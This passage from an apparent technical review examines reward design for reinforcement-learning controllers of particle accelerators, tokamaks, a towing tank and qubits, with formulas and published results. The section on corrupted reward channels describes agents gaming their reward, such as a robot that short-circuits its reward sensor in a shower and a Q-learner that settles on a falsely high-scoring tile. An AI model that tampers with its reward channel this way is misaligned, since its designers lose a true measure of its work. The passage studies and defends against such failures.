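$$r_t = \text{precision}_t - \text{penalty}_t - 1$$

The penalty equals a constant $k$ times the current precision, and is meant to apply when the policy has moved the magnets and made the result worse. The printed formula applies it when precision falls below the previous *reward*, which can never happen because precision is never negative and the reward is never positive. The formula probably should compare precision with its own previous value. If so, $k$ needs to stay below 1. The reward after a harmful move is $(1-k)\,\text{precision}_t - 1$, so if $k$ were above 1, a policy that had made the beam slightly worse would earn more by ruining it completely. The $-1$ only shifts the scale so that a perfect step earns zero.

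Awal and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying the beam and the magnets from episode to episode, and then ran it on the real line. It placed the beam within 0.19 mm of the target on average and matched the target width to within 0.7 mm, with 100% transmission. The width error was considerable, since the target widths were between 2 and 5 mm. In a separate set of tasks, the policy and a human operator positioned the beam using only the steering magnets. They were about equally accurate, but the policy took around 17 minutes and the operator about an hour. These tasks left out the focusing magnets, so they didn't test the harder part of the job.

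The live results show that the repaired reward can produce a policy that keeps the beam, but they are weaker evidence for multiplication in particular. The paper mentions the earlier failure only in passing, gives no figures for how much beam the first policies lost, and reports no run with a weighted sum for comparison. The reward is also still a proxy, because the operators ultimately want a large, stable current in the ring. That current depends on the angle of the incoming beam as well as its position and width, but the team left the angle out because the sensors at the end of the line could not supply it.

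### Strict and lenient scores on TCV

Before merging its requirements, a team has to turn each error into a score, and the shape of that conversion also affects what a policy can sacrifice. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, studied this on TCV, starting from the reward of Degrave and colleagues. They give each quantity two reference points, called "good" and "bad". An error at or below good scores 1, and an error at bad scores 0.1. In between and beyond, the score follows a smooth curve, which for an error $d$ amounts to

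$$x = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\,(d-\text{good})/(\text{bad}-\text{good})}}\right)$$

They then merge the scores with a function they call SmoothMax, though with the negative $\alpha$ they use, it is the soft minimum given above.

The default settings for plasma shape were a good point of 0.5 cm and a bad point of 5 cm. A stricter version moved these to 0 and 2.5 cm. The formula gives the following scores:

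| Error | Default score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Under the default, a policy gains nothing by improving from 0.5 cm to 0.2 cm. Tracey and colleagues tested both versions in simulation on an easy task, which was to hold a plasma in the shape it already had. They also tried a schedule that began with a bad point of 10 cm and gradually tightened it to 2.5 cm. Each result is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval:

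| Reward | Shape error (cm) | Plasma current error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Strict | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Gradually tightened | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The strict reward cut the shape error by 65%, and its interval is well separated from the default's. The default policies had stopped improving at an error close to 0.5 cm, below which their reward did not increase. The schedule did no better than the default, although it ended at the same strict setting and stayed there for the last 40% of training. The team suspects that the part of the algorithm that predicts future reward could not adapt fast enough to a changing reward formula. Exploration also tends to decline during training, so the strict phase may have come too late.

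The second task was much harder. An X-point is a place in the plasma's cross-section where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes. In a "snowflake" two of them sit close together. The policy had to create two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together, and the team wanted them placed more accurately. This time it applied the strict settings to the X-point score, either from the start or in a second phase after ordinary training. A control group got the second phase with the reward unchanged:

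| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Strict from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
| Default, then strict | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Default, then more default | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |

The strict reward helped on the easy task but ruined results on the hard one when used from the start. When introduced in a second phase, it cut the X-point error on the hard task by 57% compared with the default.

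The wide intervals limit what these comparisons can show. The default's interval for X-point error runs from about 0.18 to 1.16 cm and contains the whole interval for strict fine-tuning. The control group is a better comparison for strict fine-tuning because it had just as much training, and their intervals are far apart. The X-point errors alone don't show that strict training from scratch is worse, since its interval overlaps all the others. However, its shape and current errors are clearly worse than those of the fine-tuned policies, and when the team inspected its runs, most had failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. The control group did slightly better than strict fine-tuning on shape and current, which may reflect a trade-off, but those differences are within the noise.

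The score curve explains most of the failure. When a policy moves the second X-point from 10 cm to 8 cm away from its target, the default score rises by about 0.011 and the strict score by about 0.00015. The strict score therefore rewards the same progress about seventy times less, and random exploration already makes the returns noisy. On the easy task, the plasma began at its target, so the policy never had to cross the flat part of the curve.

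Tracey and colleagues add that the soft minimum made matters worse. Matching the plasma's outline might help a policy discover how to form an X-point, but improving the outline barely raises the merged reward while the X-point score dominates. The derivative above suggests that it can even lower the reward. With $\alpha = -5$, equal weights and an X-point score of zero, raising the outline score from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the merged reward from 0.055 to 0.038.

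A reward that describes the goal more faithfully can therefore be harder to learn from. The formula has to rank the finished policies correctly, and it also has to guide a bad policy towards a better one. Strictness helped with the first and hurt the second. Training first on a lenient reward and then on a strict one separates the two jobs. (Potential-based shaping, a way of adding guidance without changing which policy is best, addresses the same conflict.)

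A stricter curve isn't always more faithful, either, because the return adds up scores over time. A plasma with a steady error of 1.25 cm has the same average error as one that spends half its time at zero error and half at 2.5 cm. The default curve gives the steady plasma 0.76 and the uneven one 0.71, but the strict curve gives them 0.37 and 0.55. The strict curve, with its good point at zero, falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the high scores at zero error more than make up for the low scores at 2.5 cm. A team that needs a steady plasma would have to penalise the variation separately.

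The results on the real tokamak, TCV, were mixed. On the easy task, the strict policy had a shape error of 0.178 cm in simulation, compared with 0.350 cm for an updated default policy. On TCV, the strict policy's error was larger than the default's, at 0.863 cm against 0.698 cm. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, and the plasma's electrical resistance in the strict policy's discharge may have been near the edge of the range the policy had trained on. The team concluded that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit on the easy task. For the snowflake, the X-point error on TCV was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. But growing vertical oscillations ended the discharge 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, and the error figure covers only the time before control was lost.

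### Tokamak rewards since 2025

Later tokamak work has kept most of this method. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of score and a soft minimum with $\alpha = -5$ for the first reinforcement-learning controllers of plasma shape on DIII-D. They combined three scores, for the boundary, the plasma's centre and the X-point. Their good point was zero, as in the strict TCV reward, but their bad point was 8 cm. With these settings, an error of 0.5 cm scores 0.91 and an error of 5 cm still scores 0.27, so reducing the error raises the reward both near the target and far from it. Training episodes ended if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm. The policies also started close to their target shape, which made the search easier.

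A soft minimum evens out the scores in the simulator, but they may still be uneven on the real machine. Over eleven DIII-D discharges, Subbotin and colleagues' later controllers mostly kept the boundary within 1.2 cm and the centre within 0.7 cm, but the X-point was typically about 4 cm off vertically. The team attributes the X-point error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which training did not control.

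Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, applied a similar reward to a policy that had to move between 120 different shapes. They chose the soft minimum so that the policy wouldn't sacrifice the boundary for the X-point, or the reverse. In simulation, this worked well for an ordinary shape, with errors of 2.0 cm for the boundary and 1.7 cm for the X-point. When the target X-point was as far out as any in the data, the errors were 5.2 and 8.2 cm because the power supplies were close to their voltage limits, which a different rule for combining the requirements wouldn't change.

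The EAST start-up policy of Adishchev and colleagues shows how easily an extra reward term can bring back trade-offs between objectives. They rejected a weighted sum because it "lets the policy trade one objective for another", and used a soft minimum instead. But they then added the bonus for the diverted state, which is so large that even a badly shaped diverted plasma scores at least as well as a perfectly shaped one resting against the wall. Around the transition, the policy stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified, as did almost every version the team trained. The policy reliably met only the requirements whose violation ended the episode. The team argues that the unusual shape makes the transition smoother. If that's right, the problem is with the targets, which simply increased linearly.

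These three studies share several authors at one company, Next Step Fusion, so their use of the soft minimum does not reflect three independent choices. Other groups combine requirements differently. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, multiply a score for stored energy by a score for the edge safety factor. The reward for the LIGO controller also multiplies scores. Their simulated plasma is on the scale of ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. The two quantities are hard to control separately because raising the plasma current increases the energy and lowers the safety factor. Each score falls to 0.1 at a chosen error, 200 megajoules for energy and 2.0 for the safety factor, and these two numbers set the relative importance of the errors, as weights would in a sum.

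Designers can also merge objectives later in the learning algorithm. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, compares adding up the rewards with predicting future reward separately for each objective and then combining the results. The combination is still a weighted sum, so designers still have to decide what a policy may trade away.

A plain average has also worked on a real machine. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to scores for plasma current, radial position and vertical position in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*. They compared one discharge under the conventional controller with one under the policy. The average radial error fell from 1.6 to 0.5 cm with the policy. The average current error stayed at about 6 kA, but the largest grew from 19 to 32 kA. The team suggests the policy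 prioritized radial position.

However, with equal weights, the formula rewards accuracy in current more than accuracy in radial position. Near the target, a 1% error in current lowers its score by about 0.10, while a 1% error in radial position lowers its score by only about 0.02. The larger current errors therefore probably have another cause, such as differences between the simulator and the machine. To see what a reward favours, a designer has to check both the weights and how fast each score changes over the errors that the machine is likely to produce.

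Guo and colleagues also found that their policy relied heavily on one pair of coils and reduced the current in another pair, which the machine normally uses to control vertical position. They warn that this may leave less margin against vertical instability in more demanding plasmas and want to add stability to the reward. Replacing the average with a product or a soft minimum would not have prevented this, because none of the three scores measured that margin.

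## Using noisy or biased measurements as reward

A simulator can compute a beam's position or a plasma's outline exactly. On a real machine the reward comes from instruments and inherits their errors. Whether an error changes what a policy learns depends less on its size than on what it varies with. Suppose the measured reward is $\hat r = r + b(s,a) + \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the reward a perfect instrument would give, $b(s,a)$ is a systematic error that may depend on the state and the action, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero in every state and for every action. Then

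$$E\Bigl[\sum_k \gamma^k \hat r_k\Bigr] = E\Bigl[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Bigr] + E\Bigl[\sum_k \gamma^k\, b(s_k,a_k)\Bigr]$$

The noise has dropped out of the expected return, so it cannot change which policy scores highest. A constant bias $b$ is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. But if $b$ varies, a policy can increase its return by going where the instrument reads too high, and collecting more data reduces the random error without removing this bias.

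Zero-mean sensor noise can bias a reward. If the reward penalises the square of an error $e$, and the sensor adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average penalty is $e^2 + \sigma^2$. The added $\sigma^2$ is a constant shift if the noise is the same everywhere. But if one actuator shakes the sensor, the formula penalises using that actuator, regardless of its effect on the experiment.

### Selecting on a few readings

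Zero-mean noise does its damage when somebody, or some algorithm, picks a winner from a small number of readings. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which the magnet setting with the best reading owes part of its lead to lucky noise. Averaging $n$ readings of each setting divides the noise variance by $n$. With $\sigma_G^2$ again the variance of the true values, a setting whose readings average $\bar m$ above the overall mean then has an expected true excess of

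$$E[G \mid \bar m] = \bar m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/n}$$

If the measurement noise and the true values have equal variances, a single reading of 3.0 above the average implies a true excess of only 1.5. If 3.0 is the mean of nine readings, the estimate rises to 2.7, provided their errors are independent. Readings taken within a minute share any slow drift in the instrument, which averaging does not remove.

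When every setting has the same noise, the best reading still belongs to the best bet. Unequal noise can change the order. With a true variance of 1, a reading of 3.0 with noise variance 1 implies 1.5, but a reading of 2.5 with noise variance 0.25 implies 2.0. Picking the highest reading therefore favours badly measured settings, which is one reason to discount rewards for their uncertainty. (If very large errors are fairly common, the highest readings may be almost all error, and keeping a policy close to a trusted one does not always help.)

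### Overestimated values

Many learning algorithms make such selections at every update. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best-looking actions from then on. After each step it moves that estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose $s'$ offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54. The target is then too high by $1.54\gamma$ on average, although each estimate is unbiased on its own. This is maximisation bias. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, describe how it feeds on itself, as inflated values spread backwards to the states that lead to them. A uniform overestimate would leave the ranking of actions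 alone, but the bias is larger where estimates are noisier or there are more actions to choose from.

A double estimator avoids this overestimation by using one set of estimates to pick the action and a second, independent set to estimate its value. In the example, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, the true value. The method tends to underestimate slightly when the actions differ in value. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same unit noise, the first set picks the worse action about 24% of the time, so the double estimate of the best value averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work on cross-validation from 1974 and its use in Q-learning to 2010.

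Independent estimates are harder to get with neural networks. A popular version called Double DQN uses a delayed copy of the network as the second estimator, but the copy has many of the same errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions on different samples of past experience. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, though training ran 11% slower. For continuous commands such as coil currents, *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, which trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. None of these methods can correct a biased instrument, because both estimates learn from the same readings and share their bias.

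### Noise in a towing tank

*Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used TD3 to reduce the drag on a cylinder about 5 cm across as a carriage towed it through a tank. Two small cylinders just behind it could spin to narrow its wake. Each 40-second tow was one episode. Ten times a second, the policy received the measured drag and lift coefficients and set the two spin speeds. The algorithm updated the policy between tows. The team had already tested constant spin speeds in 169 tows, so they knew what to expect. The best of these tows spun the small cylinders at full speed in opposite directions and reduced the drag coefficient from 1.17 to 0.72, with almost no lift.

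They compared three set-ups. Two of them passed the force readings through a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from earlier readings with each new reading, weighted by how reliable each is. For positive drag, the rewards and results were:

| Case | Reward | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $-C_D^2 - 0.1\,C_L^2$ | Yes | Drag near 0.72 after about 10 tows, or half an hour |
| II | $-C_D^2 - 0.1\,C_L^2$ | No | Drag and lift still high after 200 tows |
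| III | $-C_D^2$ | Yes | Drag near 0.83 and lift up to 0.77 until about tow 155, then drag near 0.72 and little lift |

Without the filter, the policy never learned to use the second small cylinder properly. Fan and colleagues conclude that noise reduction is necessary in experiments. If the noise was zero-mean and equally strong at all spin speeds, squaring it lowered every reward by the same amount on average, so the best strategy was the same in cases I and II and the noise only made it harder to find. The experiment can't show how the noise did this, because the filtered forces were used for both the policy's observations and the reward. A case with a filtered reward and unfiltered observations would have separated the two effects. The paper also shows only one training run per case.

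A filter cannot always separate instrument noise from rapid changes in the real force, so heavy filtering can hide the shaking that a lift penalty is meant to prevent.

Case III differs from the simulated cylinder with two jets, where a reward for low drag alone favoured a lopsided strategy. In the tank, the strategy with the least drag also had almost no lift, so the drag-only reward had the right optimum, but the policy took about a hundred tows to get past a mediocre strategy. The lift term lowered the reward for the mediocre strategy relative to the best one. Based on the average coefficients, reducing drag from 0.83 to 0.72 raises the reward by about 0.17 under the drag-only formula and 0.23 when the formula also penalises lift.

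In the second task in the same tank, an action-dependent error can enter the reward through a calculation. The reward was the power saved by lower drag minus the power lost to friction on the spinning cylinders. Fan and colleagues computed the friction loss from a standard formula, in which it grows with the cube of the spin speed, rather than measuring it. By their figures, the saving at full speed is about 0.45 and the friction loss about 0.37, in dimensionless units. If the formula understated the friction loss by a fifth, correcting it would remove nearly all of the 0.08 net saving, and the uncorrected reward would favour speeds that are too high.

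The policy's best result on this task was slightly above the best for constant spin, which came at about 80% of full speed. Fan and colleagues suggest that varying the speed during a tow helped. The selection effect could also explain the difference, since the best measured result from many noisy tows will usually overstate the true performance.

### A success threshold at the PSI cyclotron

Noise also limits how strictly a team can define a good result. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) used TD3 to train policies on a working 72 MeV proton cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Every ten seconds, the policy set fourteen currents and voltages. The main measurement was the beam's phase, its timing relative to the accelerating voltage, at eight probes. The team trained at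 a beam current of 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the 2 milliamperes used to set up the machine, because this gave reliable phase readings with little risk of making components radioactive.

Apart from a large penalty for triggering a safety interlock, the reward was

$$R = -\tfrac12\left[\tanh\frac{E_{\text{phase}}}{10} + \tanh\frac{\Delta I_{\text{loss}}}{30}\right] - \lambda\,\overline{|I_{\text{trim}}|}$$

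$E_{\text{phase}}$ is the square root of a weighted sum of squared phase errors, with the largest weights near the beam's exit. $\Delta I_{\text{loss}}$ is the beam loss above its minimum. The last term penalizes use of the twelve trim coils, which make local corrections to the magnetic field. An episode ended in success once the reward passed −0.08.

Even a perfectly tuned machine would score below zero, because noise in the measurements appears as phase error and squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling. Readings would pass a threshold too close to zero only by chance, while a much lower threshold would accept a badly tuned beam. Haj Tahar and colleagues chose −0.08 as a compromise between the noise of the phase probes and the physicists' definition of good tuning, and refined it in simulation.

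They equate −0.08 with phase errors of about 1° and average trim-coil use below 20% of the range. The printed weights don't quite fit this, because they add up to 18, and a 1° error at every probe would alone give a penalty of 0.20. If the software scaled the weights to add up to one, that penalty would be 0.05, which leaves some of the 0.08 for the other terms.

The threshold also leaves room for beam loss. With perfect phases and idle trim coils, a reward of −0.08 corresponds to a loss of about 4.8 nanoamperes above the minimum, if the formula uses the same units as the machine's 30-nanoampere warning level. A loss of that size is safe, but trained policies usually got below 1 nanoampere. The team kept the threshold at −0.08 for the first overnight test, in which the protons made 74 turns before leaving the machine. Beam losses rose gradually during the night without triggering an interlock,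 and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them to near zero. For the tests at 89 and 60 turns, the team tightened the threshold to −0.06, and losses stayed low.

The looser threshold may well have let the losses grow, because a policy could satisfy it even as they did. But the 74-turn set-up was also the hardest to learn, taking 1,117 training steps and triggering 51 interlocks, compared with 114 steps and no interlocks at 89 turns. A team could test this by running the same set-up with both thresholds. It could also require several consecutive readings above the threshold before declaring success, since stopping at the first good reading favors readings inflated by noise.

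### Rewards from single qubit measurements

Quantum devices are an extreme case because each measurement of a qubit gives one of only two outcomes. The usual goal is to maximize fidelity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the prepared state or operation matches the target. Estimating fidelity accurately after every attempt would take far too many measurements.

Herb, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum control of solid state qubits via Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that use a single measurement but equal the fidelity on average. They worked with simulations of nuclear spins near a defect in diamond. Suppose the target is a qubit in state 0. Half the time, the reward is simply 1. The other half, the controller measures the qubit and the reward is 1 for the outcome 0 and −1 for the outcome 1. If an attempt yields 0 with probability $p$, the average reward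 is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2p-1) = p$$

which is exactly the fidelity. For $n$ qubits the procedure draws from a standard set of measurements, the Pauli operators. Write $t_i$ for the average that the target state would give for operator $i$, and $d = 2^n$. The procedure picks operator $i$ with probability $t_i^2/d$, measures an outcome $e_i$ of 1 or −1, and gives the reward $e_i/t_i$. The expected reward is then

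$$\sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{d}\cdot\frac{E[e_i]}{t_i} = \frac1d\sum_i t_i\,E[e_i] = F$$

the fidelity again. A similar construction works for quantum gates. In a test on one gate, policies trained on the exact fidelity did best and those trained on the unbiased single-measurement reward came next. Two other single-measurement rewards did worse, one of them based on a lower bound for the fidelity. This favours the unbiased reward, but the rewards also differ in how noisy they are, so the test does not isolate the effect of bias.

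In *Model-Free Quantum Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Sivak, Eickbusch and colleagues simulated a policy that prepared states of an oscillator through an attached qubit. A single measurement gave a reward of 1 or −1, which in the simplest case averaged $2F-1$, where $F$ is the fidelity. Individual rewards are poor evidence of which policy is better. If two policies have fidelities of 0.9 and 0.8, the worse one gets the higher reward in 8% of paired attempts, the better one does in 18%, and they tie in the rest. Sivak and colleagues nevertheless chose not to repeat measurements. Each attempt tried slightly different commands, and the algorithm made a small update after every batch of 1,000 attempts, so most of the noise cancelled.

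After four million simulated attempts, this gave fidelities above 0.99 for all ten target states, which had exactly one to ten photons. With the same number of attempts, the classical search method Nelder–Mead reached that level for two of the states and simulated annealing for one. Repeated readings of the same setting are useful when choosing a final setting, but during training, an algorithm that takes small steps can learn more if those readings are taken at different settings.

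More attempts do not help if the reward measurement is wrong. Sivak and colleagues warn that the policy's learning can be biased by errors in the reward circuit, the operations that transfer information from the oscillator to the qubit before the measurement. Some errors only weaken the reward signal. If the readout reports the wrong outcome with a fixed probability $q$, whatever the state, the average reward becomes $(1-2q)(2F-1)$, which ranks policies exactly as before when $q$ is below one half. A miscalibrated operation is worse because the state most likely to earn a reward of 1 may no longer be the target.

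They therefore recommend reward circuits that experimenters can calibrate independently to high accuracy. For a more complicated family of targets, they had only an approximate circuit. They used the same circuit to score progress on those targets, so the score could not have revealed the circuit's bias.

### A reading that predicts reward without causing it

A learner can choose poor actions even when its reward is accurate, if it misjudges what a sensor reading means. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a toy example in which a dog must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. High air pressure makes sunshine likely, and the dog can see a barometer but not the pressure. It can press a button that sets the barometer to "high". Going out without a coat gives a reward of 8 in sunshine and −8 in rain, going out with one gives 4 in rain and −8 in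 sunshine, and each turn spent waiting or pressing the button gives −1.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 82%, and going out without a coat gives an average reward of about 5.1. After a button press, the chance is 50% and the average reward for the same choice is 0. The best strategy is to wait until the barometer rises by itself. Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem ten times each. A2C is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from what its current policy does. It found the best strategy every time, with an average reward of 4.15. DQN is off-policy and reuses stored experience from earlier behaviour. It learned to press the button in all ten runs, with an average reward of 2.05. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time.

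Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's stored experience mixes genuine high barometer readings with forced ones and doesn't record which action came before each reading. The algorithm would then assign "barometer high" an average value that is too high for a forced reading. This is plausible, but he compared only one on-policy and one off-policy algorithm, both with default settings, so the result doesn't show that off-policy learning fails in general. The towing tank and cyclotron policies were also trained with an off-policy algorithm, and both learned good behaviour.

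The same confusion could arise wherever an actuator affects a sensor directly, as when a magnet's stray field shifts the reading of a nearby probe. A simple precaution is to include recent actions in the observation. In Ashton's first experiment, where each day's pressure was independent of the last, knowing the previous action would have been enough to tell a forced reading from a genuine one.

### Corrupted reward channels

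Had the dog's reward been the barometer reading itself, pressing the button would have been the right answer to the wrong question, and both algorithms should have learned it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this kind of failure. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

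$$\hat R(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot R(s)\bigr)$$

One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum.

Their first result is that no algorithm can solve the problem without some knowledge of how the channel fails. For any world with true reward $\dot R$, there is a possible mirror world with true reward $1-\dot R$ and a corruption that produces identical readings. A policy behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with a policy that knows the world. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

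A learner can fail even if it knows that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones in which a policy that maximises observed reward loses almost all the true reward it could have earned. A Bayesian learner that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward also fails in these cases, because it cannot tell from its observations which reading is false. In one example, a grid of 25 tiles had one good tile with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of about 0.01.

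A learner can guard against corrupted readings by checking a state's reward from other states. If at most $q$ states corrupt the readings taken there, the learner can recover a state's true reward by observing it from more than $2q$ states and taking the majority, or from a single state where the readings are known to be sound. Redundant instruments do the same job in a laboratory. With three sensors, the majority reading can still be correct when one sensor fails, provided that their faults are independent. If two of the sensors share a faulty amplifier, they can agree on a wrong reading and override the good sensor.

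The interlocks at the PSI cyclotron are a simple version of such a check. They triggered, with a large reward penalty, when a phase reading was invalid, a loss monitor returned no defined value, or the extracted current differed from its normal level by more than 20%. Without the check on current, a policy might have scored well on beam loss by extracting very little beam.

When no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. With four good tiles on the grid, it raised the average true reward to between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the cut-off, but with one good tile the average was between 0.05 and 0.38.

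### Errors that are harmless or helpful

A designer who finds an error in a reward doesn't always need to fix it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which shifts probability towards actions that score above the policy's current average. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preference for option $y$ grows at the rate

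$$\pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y) - V\bigr]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the option's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward under the current policy. Two kinds of error usually do little harm. If a poor option gets an incorrect reward that is still below the policy's initial average, training pushes the policy away from it regardless. If an option is very improbable at the start, the factor $\pi(y)$ keeps its influence small.

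An error in the reward can also speed up training. Suppose the best option has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, and the preference for the mediocre option initially grows about 18 times as fast as that for the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can stall near a mediocre option for an arbitrarily long time if the best one's initial probability is low enough. If the mediocre option is wrongly given a reward of −1, the policy moves straight towards the best option instead of stalling.

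They found a similar effect when training a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, a model given half credit for each could end up meeting only the easy one, while a model rewarded only for meeting both learned to meet both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

The proofs cover a single decision with exact gradients, and the experiments use language models, so their relevance to controllers of physical machines is untested. But the towing tank experiment fits the pattern if low drag was the only true objective, because the lift penalty was then an error that helped by making a mediocre strategy score worse. The bonus for the diverted state in the EAST start-up reward served a similar purpose.

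Shang and colleagues' guarantee that errors on improbable options are harmless covers a fixed length of training, and the highest initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length grows. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore matter in a longer one, or when training starts from a policy that already uses the wrongly scored option.

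## Rewarding outcomes that arrive late

An accurate reward can still mislead a learner if it arrives long after the action that earned it. On laboratory machines, delays have three sources. Sensor readings may be late because filtering and processing take time, so the policy acts on the machine's state from some steps ago. An action may also take time to have an effect, as when a magnet near the start of a beam line sends particles into the wall several metres further on. Finally, it may be impossible to tell whether the experiment worked until it ends, or until somebody inspects the equipment weeks later.

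A reward that arrives late can still be correct. Bukov, Day and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning in Different Phases of Quantum Control*, simulated qubits and let a policy switch a magnetic field between two strengths to move them from one quantum state to another. The reward was zero until the end of the episode and then equalled the fidelity. This matched their goal exactly, since they did not care which states the qubits passed through on the way. They switched discounting off and included the time in the observation, which gave the policy the number of steps remaining. The results were comparable to those of established control methods. But episodes in two of their examples had only 48 and 60 steps, compared with 10,000 steps in one second of plasma control on TCV, and training took 20,000 episodes, half of which replayed the best sequence so far.

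### Late harm and the discount factor

Suppose a controller issues commands 10,000 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, and one of its habits damages the machine a second later. (The TCV controller used this rate and discount. The damage and the other discount factors below are made up for illustration and are not any facility's settings.) At the moment of the decision, a penalty for the damage has a weight of

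$$0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2\times10^{-44}$$

A designer can list the cost, measure it perfectly and penalise it heavily, and training will still ignore it. Giving the damage half weight takes a discount factor of $0.5^{1/10{,}000}$, or about 0.99993:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 ms | Weight after 100 ms | Weight after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 ms | 0.37 | 0.00004 | $2\times10^{-44}$ |
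| 0.999 | 100 ms | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 1 s | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99993 | 1.4 s | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The discount applies per step, so the horizon in seconds also depends on the control rate. A team that speeds up its loop from 1 to 10 kHz and keeps $\gamma = 0.99$ shortens the horizon from 100 to 10 milliseconds without changing the reward formula. It is safer to choose a time constant $\tau$ in seconds and compute $\gamma = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length.

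A delay is less harmful when it is the same for every reward. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines a delay of $k$ steps, in which every reward arrives $k$ steps late and the last step delivers any rewards still outstanding. In a long episode, this multiplies all returns by about $\gamma^k$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking can change when penalties have different delays. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives after 10 steps keeps 90% of its weight, while one that arrives after 100 steps keeps 37%.

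### Finding the action responsible

Raising the discount factor gives late harm more weight but makes learning harder. Q-learning and similar methods update each estimate from the estimate one step later, so information about a late reward travels back one step at a time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates these methods need can grow exponentially with the delay.

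This can happen in a fixed chain of states with a single reward at the end. If each estimate is the average of all its past targets, every extra step of delay multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 2.7. The estimate for a state ten steps before the reward then takes more than 20,000 episodes to get halfway to its correct value. A constant learning rate of 0.1 reduces this to a little over 100 episodes, but the estimates never settle if the rewards are noisy.

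An algorithm can avoid this slow relay by learning from the total return of each episode, but then its estimate of each action's effect includes the noise from everything that happens later. Suppose an early voltage changes the return by 1, and each of the 10,000 later steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The return then has a standard deviation of 10, and a team would need about 800 episodes with each voltage for the difference to reach two standard errors. With far fewer episodes, which voltage looks better depends mostly on chance.

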